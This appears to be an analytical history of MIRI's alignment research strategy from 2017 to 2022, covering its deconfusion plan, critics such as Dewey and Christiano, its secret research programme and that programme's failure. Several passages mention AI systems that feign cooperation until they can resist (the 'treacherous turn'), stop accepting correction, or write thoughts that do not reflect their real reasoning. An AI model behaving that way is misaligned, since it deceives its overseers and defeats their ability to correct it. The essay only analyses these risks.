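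The dialogue makes MIRI's view much easier to understand, but it is not evidence that the view is true. Readers side with Beth because they know about Newton's theory, but nobody knows whether there is a comparable theory of intelligence to discover. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by comparing person-years of effort, ranking AI safety above the steam engine and probably below the Apollo programme.

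Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* rejects another of Yudkowsky's comparisons, this one with computer security, where engineers assume that an adversary will look for every weakness. Pope argues that systems in training do not face adversaries to the same extent, and that raising children is a closer parallel. MIRI would answer that a strong enough search will find weaknesses in the standard it optimizes for, even without an adversary. This answer depends on the claim that strong optimizers must be aimed precisely.

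Even people who like the analogy can draw a different lesson from it. According to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, Newtonian mechanics was very useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient. Astrodynamics, the study of spacecraft trajectories, only really developed from the 1930s, and engineers had many other problems to solve. This is compatible with the necessity claim but makes the timing claim harder to believe. Newton published his laws in 1687, 282 years before anyone walked on the Moon, and MIRI's concepts would have to arrive early enough for other people to do everything else.

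### Who would use the concepts

Clear concepts would make nobody safer until a developer used them to build something. MIRI had described this part of its plan in a fundraising post in December 2017. MIRI (2017) started from a good long-term future, asked what would most likely have led to it, and repeated the question until it reached something that people could do at the time:

- A good long-term future requires a stable period in which people can work out what they want without being in a hurry.
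- To reach such a period, somebody first has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause a catastrophe.
- Ending it will take some new technology, and the quickest way to get one is to have AGI carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
- This takes a minimal aligned AGI, meaning an aligned system with no more ability than those tasks demand. MIRI expected every additional ability to make alignment harder.
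- The project that builds it must be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend time on safety. It also needs tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. Its developers must know what problem each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
- Developers can have that understanding only if leading researchers deliberately steer towards designs that are easy to understand. MIRI expected that most other designs would take years of extra work to align afterwards, if anyone could do it.

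MIRI meant its research to help steer AGI development toward approaches that were easier to align. Its researchers hoped to identify these approaches by becoming less confused, and then to tell the leading developers about them. MIRI was generally on good terms with these developers.

The plan is more modest than the necessity claim in that MIRI called it the "mainline" route to success and wrote that less likely routes also deserved resources. But it has six links. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the others, all six would hold about 26% of the time. The 80% is invented, and a low total would not refute MIRI, which was looking for the best available route and never promised that it was likely to work. The calculation does show how much had to go right outside MIRI.

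MIRI did not believe that any existing project met its conditions. In the 2018 update, Soares was content to hold the ideas back until they were clearer or a suitable project asked for them. So by giving up outreach, MIRI left it to others to create such a project and persuade its team to seek MIRI's help.

### How precise the aim has to be

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had examined much of this reasoning before Soares wrote the update. His *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) assessed the largest part of the Agent Foundations agenda. Soares and Fallenstein had used "highly reliable agent designs" to mean agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. Dewey understood the work as a search for complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making.

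He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of description would provide that confidence.

His preferred alternative came largely from Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. They would also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond by acting cautiously and checking with people. A disastrous decision could then come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

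Christiano's argument for this approach contradicts the first step of Soares's. He wrote that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of it killing the user. He compared the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them. He argued that a system that starts anywhere in the crater will keep accepting correction and end up in the right place, so developers only have to get it into the crater, which takes much less precision than hitting the point.

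Soares had replied to Dewey in 2017 that MIRI did not expect every small bug to end in disaster. He worried about small mistakes early in the design that make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The choice seemed minor, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares thought a careful team's AGI project would most likely fail because the team could not build AGI at all, or because it saw plainly that its system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable time. He considered catastrophe a less likely failure.

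That version of the claim about precision is more believable, and it explains why MIRI wanted to start so early. But it does not answer the point about the crater. If a system that is roughly right accepts correction, people can repair even a bad early choice. The disagreement is about whether a system much more capable than people would keep accepting correction, and neither man could settle that by pointing to an existing system.

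Dewey thought early failures would probably help. If a lack of basic theory exposed developers to many unforeseen problems, some should show up in weaker systems, and researchers looking for them would notice. He granted that some problems would not show up early. A system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

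### Dewey's probabilities

Dewey thought there was about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at all. As far as he could find, nobody had ever used a complete description of this sort to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The obvious candidates, AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction, did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. One might in principle describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, but this would not necessarily show how the network could fail.

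He also counted the fact that few AI researchers were keen on the work as a point against it. Taking this into account, he gave a 20% chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help developers build aligned systems, assuming people did relatively little other alignment research. But other research was going on, and he was about 75% confident that some of it, especially learning to reason from people, was more promising. He finally put the chance that MIRI's theory would be very helpful at about 10%.

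Soares answered the point about precedents with other examples. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had been much more useful, as had Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. Such theory helps researchers judge which tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress. This is a fair reply to the charge that theory never helps, but it does not show that MIRI's theory would be more like Pearl's than like AIXI.

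One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it, and estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Christiano agreed that more discussion would turn up more problems. But he replied that his proposal was easier to criticise because it was concrete enough to write as code, and that many of its problems would come up for MIRI too. For instance, Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors had reliability problems much like those of ordinary machine learning.

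Dewey thought even a 10% chance was high enough to justify some funding, because hardly anyone else would do the work. He considered MIRI's size at the time about right. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar argument by Victoria Krakovna, who treats safety research as a portfolio. She argued that MIRI's research was worth having, even if it was controversial, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. That is a good reason for a funder to keep one such group going, but it does not support the stronger view that everyone else's efforts will fail without it.

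### From theory to an aligned system

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why the research was so important. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later described the supposed route from theory to safety as vague, and distinguished four versions of it:

- **Incidental utility.** The research is of some use, for example by showing how flawed decision procedures could make an AI system fail.
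- **Deconfusion.** People who are less confused about agency will be better at avoiding, detecting and fixing safety problems, even if they never find an exact theory.
- **Precise specification.** The research produces a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
- **Prediction.** The research produces a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one built by methods that nobody understands.

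Incidental utility is the easiest version to defend, because it is the only one that does not imply that alignment is impossible without the research. Rice and Manheim use logical notation to show how much more prediction demands than precise specification. They use P(x) to mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires it to be true for every system (∀x P(x)).

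They also write out the whole case for giving the research priority as a single condition:

S and not M and (I or (F and U) or R)

Here S means that AI safety matters, M that safety research on machine learning is promising, and I that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help. F means that people can find a precise theory, U that they can use it to align AGI, and R that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. The case for priority depends on "not M", so it fails if safety research on machine learning is promising, however good the theory is.

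Soares's update mostly fits the deconfusion version. So does a remark by Demski, which Rice and Manheim quote. Demski doubted that there is any "true rationality" to discover, but thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. But Soares also wrote about precision and hoped for something like the equations of electromagnetism, though most of his colleagues did not expect the answer to be nearly so compact. It matters which version he meant because critics object to them on different grounds.

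Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argues that loose concepts are too far removed from a working system. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of ideas on top of it. Newton's laws are precise in this sense, because physicists derive orbits from them and engineers derive flight plans from the orbits. With an imprecise theory, mistakes build up after one level. Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be imprecise. Soares answered that the benefits would be general. For example, a basic understanding of how to reason about what would happen if one acted differently should make the first AGI systems easier to understand, which should help with deception, unstable goals and several other problems at once. This is plausible but very hard to test, because it does not link any result to a particular fix.

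An exact theory would escape Shah's objection, but there may not be one to find. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. A reader of *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, likewise objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that people could have thought the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical thought before Turing. It is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. But the same person conceded that some fields had stayed messy, so the history gives a reason to try but no assurance of success. Another participant, who had contributed the main result of an early paper in the area, called agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy and saw little connection between it and the AI systems now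 in development.

### Small groups and MIRI's record

Soares's favourite historical example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it and, as Soares put it, expressed the whole thing in three lines. After that, any competent physicist could learn the ideas and build on them.

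Soares concluded that a researcher can have mostly correct intuitions long before anyone can state them properly, and that small communities that think "the right kinds of thoughts" often do the early work. He also saw little point in pressing the early notes on a wide audience, who can wait for the three lines. He thought most of MIRI's research was still at the stage of Faraday's notes, at best.

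The example does not fit MIRI's plans perfectly. Maxwell could read Faraday's findings because Faraday had published them, while MIRI was about to keep most of its own private. Faraday and Maxwell also succeeded, and the many small, isolated groups whose strong intuitions came to nothing are rarely used as examples.

John Maxwell, the commenter, also worried about relying on one team. NASA sometimes had three teams write the same software independently, and the spacecraft followed the majority when the programs disagreed. He argued that one alignment team might overlook a fatal flaw, but several teams were unlikely to all miss the same one. Soares did not think MIRI should be the only group. In the update, he recommended the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley to people looking for work in the field.

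He argued that MIRI in particular was well suited to this work because it had done it before. He credited it with contributing to the understanding that AI accidents are an important risk, and with early statements of problems such as corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction). He also listed logical induction and a series of results in decision theory. He added that many of the staff had a background in physics and an interest in foundational questions. In his view, it was becoming clearer where the research should go next, and the rapid progress in machine learning outside MIRI was a good source of ideas.

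Soares admitted that he was judging this success himself, and Dewey's evidence on the question was mixed. Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, so good work by MIRI could go unrecognised. But other researchers had shown real interest in value specification and error tolerance, two other topics on MIRI's agenda, and the ones where MIRI had rated its own progress lowest. If MIRI's odd style and its distance from universities explained the lack of interest in its agent designs, they should have put people off these topics too.

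The necessity claim also doesn't imply the fit claim. Rice and Manheim note that some critics reply that machine-learning safety research removes confusion too, and that work in cognitive psychology might as well. Someone could agree with Soares that the concepts have to improve but expect people who experiment on neural networks to improve them.

### Whether there was time

The historical examples are least encouraging about how quickly deconfusion happens. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, and Maxwell published his full theory in 1865. Maxwell's version had twenty equations, which others condensed into the familiar short form about twenty years later. Soares's other example was Archimedes, who used ideas from calculus almost two thousand years before anyone turned them into a method that was easy to pass on.

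Soares also gave a quicker example from his own field. In 1998, serious people discussing the dangers of AI still said things like "we could just unplug it". By 2018, a 14-year-old could get past such arguments by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Soares believed that machine-learning researchers had begun to take the risk seriously only once the main people warning about it had stopped sounding confused. But even this progress took about sixteen years, and people had learned only how to state that there was a problem. The ideas also spread through a widely read book, which is a form of outreach.

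Soares thought that people had to resolve some confusions before they could resolve others. If a solution takes ten insights, and each takes two years and depends on the one before, it will take twenty years however many people work on it. This is a good reason not to spend effort on enlarging the field. But it is also a reason to doubt that anyone will finish in time, because developers who approach AGI by trial and error can run many experiments at once.

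Soares wrote that haste was essential and that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. But he gave no date for AGI, and he described significant disagreement inside MIRI about when to expect it. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion and pass the understanding on before anyone built AGI. That claim is the most cautious part of his argument, and a reader could accept the rest and still think MIRI's chances were poor.

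Soares also wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Many of his colleagues thought short timelines were at least plausible. Yet MIRI was not particularly focused on neural networks, and in its new programme it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. If AGI came soon, it would probably be built on principles like those of current systems, and Soares believed that such an AGI would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making such systems more robust.

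In the second part of *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that MIRI valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AGI from scratch. He thinks MIRI overlooked the possibility that developers might build a neural network without understanding intelligence, and that researchers could then use a theory of intelligence to align it. On this view, the theory could be useful even if timelines are short, but it would have to exist by the time the network does.

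## The unpublished research programme of 2017 to 2020

The search for an alternative to gradient descent was the most ambitious part of the 2017 programme. The programme's ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had written the 2014 agenda with Soares. Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the work in about 2015, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would prove useful. MIRI withheld the technical details, so outsiders know the programme mainly from MIRI's general descriptions, its annual reports and a few remarks by people who worked there.

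### What MIRI wanted to build

In its 2018 update, MIRI wrote that it wanted an optimization method similarly general to gradient descent, but transparent and easier to align from the start. Gradient descent can train one network to translate French and another to play Go, but nothing in the procedure rewards a network for working in a way that people can follow. The new method did not have to be as fast or as easy to use. MIRI warned that its algorithms would not be identifying photographs of cats any time soon, and that many ways of attempting to develop such a method were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed".

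Even so, the method eventually had to be practical, because MIRI's plan depended on developers using its ideas in an actual AGI. Soares later described the goal as "pragmatically-feasible" foundations. A developer with rivals would have little reason to choose a transparent method that needed a million times more computing power than gradient descent.

MIRI also wanted to find parts of cognition that it could make very transparent without returning to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand. Anyone can read a rule such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", but nobody managed to write enough rules to cover ordinary life. Neural networks cope better with ordinary life, but they spread what they learn over millions of numbers, and usually no single number stands for "fever". MIRI was looking for something between the two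 but gave no example.

The remaining theme was a set of experiments on alignment problems that MIRI considered deeper than any researchers had yet put into a computer environment. MIRI did not list the experiments, but it offered recruits a chance to help answer questions such as whether there is a loophole-free way to limit the amount of optimization inside an optimizer. A cap on running time leaves a loophole, because a system could use its few permitted steps to start a second program that does the rest of the search. Closing it requires a definition of optimization that also covers the second program, and "optimization" was one of the words that Soares could not explain without talking nonsense.

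Soares mentioned only one specific result, and it belonged to the older agenda. While working mainly on the new directions, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns systems that build successors like themselves. He took this as a sign that separate lines of research were beginning to connect. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and that he was no longer putting much time into papers.

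### Haskell, types and engineers

MIRI wrote much of the programme's code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Before a Haskell program runs, a checker compares the types of its parts to confirm that they fit together. A type is a label for a kind of data, such as numbers or text, and the checker rejects a program that tries to multiply a number by text.

Type theory is the mathematical study of such labels. In a system with "dependent" types, which MIRI (2019) listed among the subjects useful to a recruit, a label can contain a value. A function that joins two lists can then have the type

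List m → List n → List (m + n),

which means that it turns a list of m items and a list of n items into a list of m + n items. If a programmer writes a version that drops an item, the checker rejects it. A test reveals the mistake only if somebody happens to try lists that trigger it, whereas the type covers lists of every length.

MIRI hoped that abstractions of this kind would let people reason coherently about the systems it built. They also gave researchers quick feedback, and MIRI told recruits to expect questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" But a type checker only compares a program with the programmer's description of it. It cannot show that the description matches what people mean by "optimization", and MIRI had set out to remove confusion about the meaning of such words.

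Writing software also widened the range of people MIRI could hire. Until then, it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician who shared its tastes very closely. Now it thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could help. It wanted people as capable as Google's best programmers, but they did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. MIRI typically found them at its four-and-a-half-day "AI Risk for Computer Scientists" workshops, and it held eight of these in 2019.

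At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff within two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. One of the new engineers, Jeremy Schlatter, had worked at Google and OpenAI. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, came to work on programming languages that are efficient but still let people prove how a program will behave. Some of the new staff worked outside the 2017 programme. Evan Hubinger, for example, joined to study whether a trained system pursues the aim its developers trained it for.

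### Keeping results internal

MIRI announced in its 2018 update that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a particular benefit to safety.

MIRI left its research unpublished partly because it could not predict whether its ideas would also help people build more powerful AI. Its results might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits. An ordinary calculation to two decimal places gives 1.41 for the square root of 2, while interval arithmetic gives the range from 1.41 to 1.42, which is certain to contain the true value. This shows how large the error could be, but it does not make the calculation faster. Or the results might be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself, but which researchers relied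 on to develop the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI ought to publish the first kind of result widely, but publishing the second kind might do harm, and it could take years to find out which kind it had.

The worry that MIRI's ideas could make AI more powerful mattered most if AGI was still a long way off. If deep learning was about to produce AGI anyway, the ideas would hardly have time to have that effect. But Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

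The worry also interfered with people's thinking. Some researchers, including Soares, reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. People said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished ideas and worrying about how they looked to outsiders.

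These reports from its own staff were MIRI's main evidence that secrecy would speed up research. They are good evidence that staff felt freer, but researchers who work in secret can also take longer to discover their mistakes.

MIRI expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. It would make recruiting harder, give other researchers fewer ideas to build on, and bring MIRI less criticism and advice. Donors would find it harder to judge the work, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard on recruiting and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, but it expected to face the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. But by 2018 it considered outreach less of a strength than it once had, and it was less short of money.

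The loss of outside criticism may have been the most serious drawback of not publishing. About 16 months after he began working with MIRI, Kmett wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work in private, because he needed much more outside feedback. He therefore worked "around the edges" and helped with the closed projects when they touched on something he knew about. He was happy with the arrangement and said that Soares had given him a lot of freedom.

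*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives a more critical account of secrecy in a later MIRI project, which ran from September 2022 to September 2023 under similar restrictions. Kwa, a member of the team, said that when they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI by then, Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have quit earlier if he had heard them sooner. Bird Concept, one of the interviewers, compared MIRI's approach to the Manhattan Project, which split its work into compartments so that few people could see the whole. Former MIRI employees had complained to Bird Concept about this sort of arrangement, in which someone may have to build a component without knowing what it is for, and Kwa had heard similar complaints.

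This is only indirect evidence about the 2017 programme. Kwa's team was inexperienced and worked on different problems. The complaints from former employees are second-hand and undated, but they describe the kind of damage MIRI had predicted.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In 2018, nobody involved expected the research to stall soon. Each line of inquiry had been leading to others, and some of the researchers hoped that the work would eventually let them tackle every basic problem in aligning an AGI for limited tasks.

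In December 2019, Soares reported "steady progress", though slower than he had expected. He felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it in the wrong way. They might notice, for instance, that three seemingly unrelated problems all required order theory, the mathematics of how things come before or rank above one another. Separate pieces of theory would turn out to be the same, and the overall theory would become simpler.

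But Soares was disappointed with the concrete results, which he had expected to be more exciting by then. He had spent the time clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks, and he still thought more exciting results would come "reasonably soon".

Donors could not tell much from this. Researchers feel less and less confused both when they are discovering something real and when they are perfecting an elegant theory that applies to nothing. Concrete results would have helped to distinguish the two cases, but the programme lacked them.

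MIRI nevertheless planned to keep growing. It had spent about $6 million in 2019, more than the $4.4 million to $5.5 million it had forecast a year earlier. It expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

Within a year, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the programme. Soares said it had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He thought the work was going too slowly, given how hard alignment seemed and how soon AGI might arrive, and that MIRI would do better to look for a plan that could be ready for the first AGI systems. He gave no figures for either judgement, and he did not claim that anyone had shown the approach to be impossible.

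In March 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. They reported that they got feedback sooner, ran experiments that bore more directly on their main uncertainties, and changed direction more often. MIRI described its move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. On that account, MIRI changed course because its researchers got better at noticing that the research was not working, not because the research suddenly got worse in 2020.

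MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, compared with its estimate of $6.8 million. It attributed most of the excess to relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. The total covers the whole organisation, including the work on Agent Foundations, so it does not show what the programme itself cost.

Donors continued to support MIRI despite its secrecy. MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. It also announced a new $563,000 award from the Fund. Because it had this much support and no settled plan to offer donors, MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter.

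MIRI wound the work down gradually, telling newsletter readers that it was "scaling back". Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the research that suited them. Some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved on to different experiments while its leaders looked for a new strategy.

### Execution, difficulty or theory

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the subject might be too hard, or that the underlying theory might be flawed.

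A hypothetical example shows what evidence could separate these explanations. Suppose MIRI had built a planning program that displayed the reasons for each of its choices, and the program could solve small puzzles but not large ones. If the engineers traced the trouble to clumsy code, or ran out of time to finish the program, the execution would be at fault, and a better team could try again. If capable people tried several different designs, and all of them became hopelessly slow at about the same size of puzzle, the subject itself would look hard. If the program instead solved the large puzzles but did most of its searching in a part that nobody could read, that would count against the theory, because the aim was to find methods that stay transparent as they become more powerful.

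The attempts to rescue the programme were a partial test of why it had failed. If one had succeeded after MIRI corrected a mistake in how it did the work, poor execution would have been the likely explanation. A failed rescue would have been much less informative, since any of the three reasons could have caused it. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory in December 2020, but this is only weak evidence that it was sound, because people who have spent years on an idea are less likely to judge it neutrally.

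Outsiders would need to know what MIRI built, what it expected each prototype to do, what happened, and why it gave up each line of work to test the explanations. The nondisclosure policy kept these details private, and MIRI's announcement of the failure gave no technical details. Openness might not have settled the question, since Soares knew the work from the inside and was still uncertain. But other researchers might have found an error he was too close to see, or recognised an obstacle from their own field. Secrecy may even have been one of the failures of execution, if MIRI pursued a bad idea for longer because few people could criticise it.

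### What staff have said

Shlegeris worked on the unpublished research and spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. In November 2019 he invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his technical work there as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs, and warned that there were many questions about it he could not answer.

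He later helped to start Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In a conversation published in January 2026 (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*), he said that by 2021 MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had worked on there. This agrees with MIRI's own account, but he did not say what had gone wrong.

A MIRI employee answering potential donors during the late 2025 fundraiser gave a more favourable verdict, as a personal opinion and not MIRI's position. The employee called "the research push of 2020/2021" absolutely the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing, and described it as an ambitious project with many people pursuing a speculative idea that could have been amazing. The dates overlap with only the last year of the 2017 programme, so the employee may have meant its final stage or the efforts that followed it.

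To judge whether the idea was a good bet even though it failed, a donor would have to know how likely it had seemed to work and what else MIRI could have done with the money and the people. The employee did not give those details, and had an interest in defending MIRI's record while MIRI was asking for donations.

### Agent Foundations in 2020

Agent Foundations continued, and Soares's admission was not a judgment on it. The unpublished programme had some similarity to that work, as MIRI had said in 2018 that anyone unimpressed by logical induction would probably not like the new research either. A flaw in the programme's theory could therefore have affected both, but Soares did not identify one. The employee who answered donors in 2025 judged the two very differently, and called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

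In December 2020, MIRI named Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames among its most interesting public work of the year. A Cartesian frame describes a situation as a table, with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each way its surroundings could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a day when it might rain has a table of two rows and two columns. Older models start with an agent that has a fixed channel for sensing and acting, but Cartesian frames can divide the same situation in different ways, with either a whole committee or one of its members as the agent. Garrabrant used them to work out what it means for one agent to be part of another, and for one event to come before another.

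This work addressed the missing boundary between Emmy, the embedded agent, and her world. MIRI's other choice, "infra-Bayesianism" by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addressed how an agent like Emmy can reason well when none of the hypotheses she can consider is exactly true. Garrabrant and Demski also expanded *Embedded Agency* that year. MIRI cautioned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, most of which it still kept private.

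## The search for a new plan, 2021 to 2022

For two years after Soares announced that the 2017 programme had failed, MIRI had no main line of research. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI looked for more promising plans, gave smaller-scale support to Agent Foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme, talked with other people working on the dangers of AI, and wrote up its views. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other safety organisations, such as Redwood Research.

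This writing was a change for an organisation that had been so private. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee who often answered questions about its strategy, explained in 2022 that Soares and Yudkowsky were now less sure what would help most. They also had more time to write because they had stopped concentrating on alignment research. And they had come to think that humanity's chances would improve if more people discussed the problem candidly.

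### The conversations of late 2021

In November 2021 MIRI began publishing a long series of chat logs in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with other researchers. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) lists Richard Ngo, Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah among the other participants. The last log, between Shah and Yudkowsky, ended with an invitation for readers to question several participants, including Christiano.

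In a discussion that MIRI published that November, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would have researchers work on if he could dictate it. His first thought was "I don't know." He saw no way out through hard work alone and hoped for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that showed his picture of the problem to be wrong in a helpful way. Three years earlier, Soares's confident answer to the same question had been to clear up the confusion about optimization and agency. Yudkowsky no longer had a programme he believed in for removing that confusion, though he did not say it had stopped mattering.

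Yudkowsky had a few ideas for machine learning experiments, but they needed a large team of trustworthy people who would not publish their results, and he did not know how to assemble one. He thought little of most other safety research because, in his view, people chose projects that they knew would succeed and produce a paper. He made exceptions for Christiano and Christopher Olah. Christiano was at least looking for foundational ideas, though Yudkowsky thought his ideas were all wrong. Olah was trying to see inside neural networks, but Yudkowsky expected this work to achieve too little and to come too late.

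Much of the debate was about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's recent rate. He put the chance of a faster takeoff at around 30%. According to one reader of the debates, Ngo, and probably Christiano, thought developers should get better at overseeing the systems that come before AGI.

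The pace of takeoff matters for deconfusion because it determines what researchers will be able to study. If takeoff lasts several years, they can learn some of what they need by experimenting on systems that are powerful but not yet deadly. If it is sudden, they will have to learn most of it from theory or from much weaker systems.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

Also in November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, an attempt to work with language models, which are neural networks that produce text. It asked people to write long text adventures in which a player types what a character does and a narrator describes what happens. Before each piece of narration, the writer would also record the narrator's thoughts, such as which character is lying or why a locked door will matter later. MIRI offered $200,000 for a first set of ten adventures and another $1 million for a hundred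 more.

MIRI hoped that a language model trained on these stories would learn to write out its thoughts before narrating. Researchers could then edit a thought, for example by making a lying character honest, and check whether the story changed to match. In 2018 MIRI had wanted a transparent replacement for gradient descent, but it now accepted networks trained by gradient descent and tried to make their reasoning easier to read.

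The model's written thoughts might not be the ones that determine the story. Yudkowsky made a similar point the following year, when he wrote that people's words only trace their real thoughts. The editing test would detect some of these cases, because a model that didn't use its written thoughts would produce the same story however they were edited.

MIRI also used the project to find people who could run a large research effort without much supervision, and in 2022 Bensinger still described it as the best way for such people to get hired. But the project did not give MIRI a new direction. Bensinger later said that none of the research MIRI knew of was promising enough to concentrate on, and Bourgon did not mention the project in his account of these years.

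### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew it, and that nobody else would solve it in time either. Since survival seemed unattainable, he suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, this is

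log₂( p / (1 − p) ),

so anyone who doubles the odds adds one unit, or "bit". Starting from a 50% chance, one bit raises it to about 67%. Starting from 1%, one bit raises it only to about 2%. Yudkowsky counted the two contributions as equally dignified, although the first does far more good. He wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

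In the post, Yudkowsky also warned against planning as if alignment were easy on the grounds that humanity is doomed if it is hard. He thought that people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. If they make three, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a situation with a probability of 0.8%. The same warning applies to anyone who defends slow theoretical work by assuming that AGI is a long way off. One such assumption can still be reasonable if it is fairly likely to be true and other people are preparing for the alternatives.

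Yudkowsky did not regret MIRI's research. He wrote that nobody could be sure the problems would be too hard for MIRI until it tried, and that never finding out would have been worse. This is a reasonable defence of trying, but it is not a reason to continue.

The date made some readers wonder how much of the post was a joke. Bensinger replied, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and the last exchange were jokes. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk or that it required its researchers to be pessimistic. A year earlier he had surveyed them, and the five who replied put the risk of things going badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

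Such pessimism was not new. In 2014, Soares put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%, according to the *Financial Times*. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperation between AI researchers impressed him, but later became less hopeful again. MIRI had therefore pursued deconfusion for years while at least one of its leaders thought failure was very likely. By 2022, its leaders had also lost confidence that their research was the best way to improve the odds.

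### One attempt and a deadline

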